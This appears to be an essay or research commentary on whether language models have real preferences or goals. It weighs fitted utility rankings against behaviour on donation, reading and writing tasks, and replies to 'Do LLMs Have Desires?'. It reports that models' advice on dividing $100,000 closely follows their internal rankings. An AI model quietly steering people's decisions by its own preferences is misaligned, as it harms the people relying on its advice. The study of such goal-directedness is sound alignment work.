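The held-out choices were not used to fit the utility function, but they take the same form as those that were, with the model reading two options and answering with a letter. An accuracy of 94.4% is strong evidence that the model has a stable ranking of outcomes in that situation. Utility also rises steadily with the number of lives saved, which shows that the ranking depends on what the outcomes mean, unlike an alphabetical ranking. But a goal-directed system acts to bring about an outcome in many different circumstances, including ones where it would have to write a good essay to do so.

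The fitted rankings predicted less as the tasks became less like the original choices. They almost completely predicted which donations Slama's models would recommend, had mixed success predicting accuracy on a reading test, and had no clear effect on Zhou and Ackerman's writing tasks. On the behaviourist reading, a preference includes what the model would do in all these circumstances, so a function fitted only to its answers is incomplete. The ranking could still be part of a goal. A better test would change what the model has to do to get the outcome it ranks higher. If the model switched to whatever action now worked, its ranking would explain more than just its answers.

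*Do LLMs Have Desires?* suggests that we should assume language models have no desires until there is evidence that they do, and that disturbing preferences found in forced choices are probably not a safety concern. The first suggestion is reasonable for the utilities in this experiment. The second does not account for people asking models to choose on their behalf. When Slama and colleagues asked models how to divide $100,000 among 36 entities, the amounts closely followed the models' rankings, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.91. A charity that followed such advice would send less money to the entities the model ranked low, even if the model would make no effort to bring that about.
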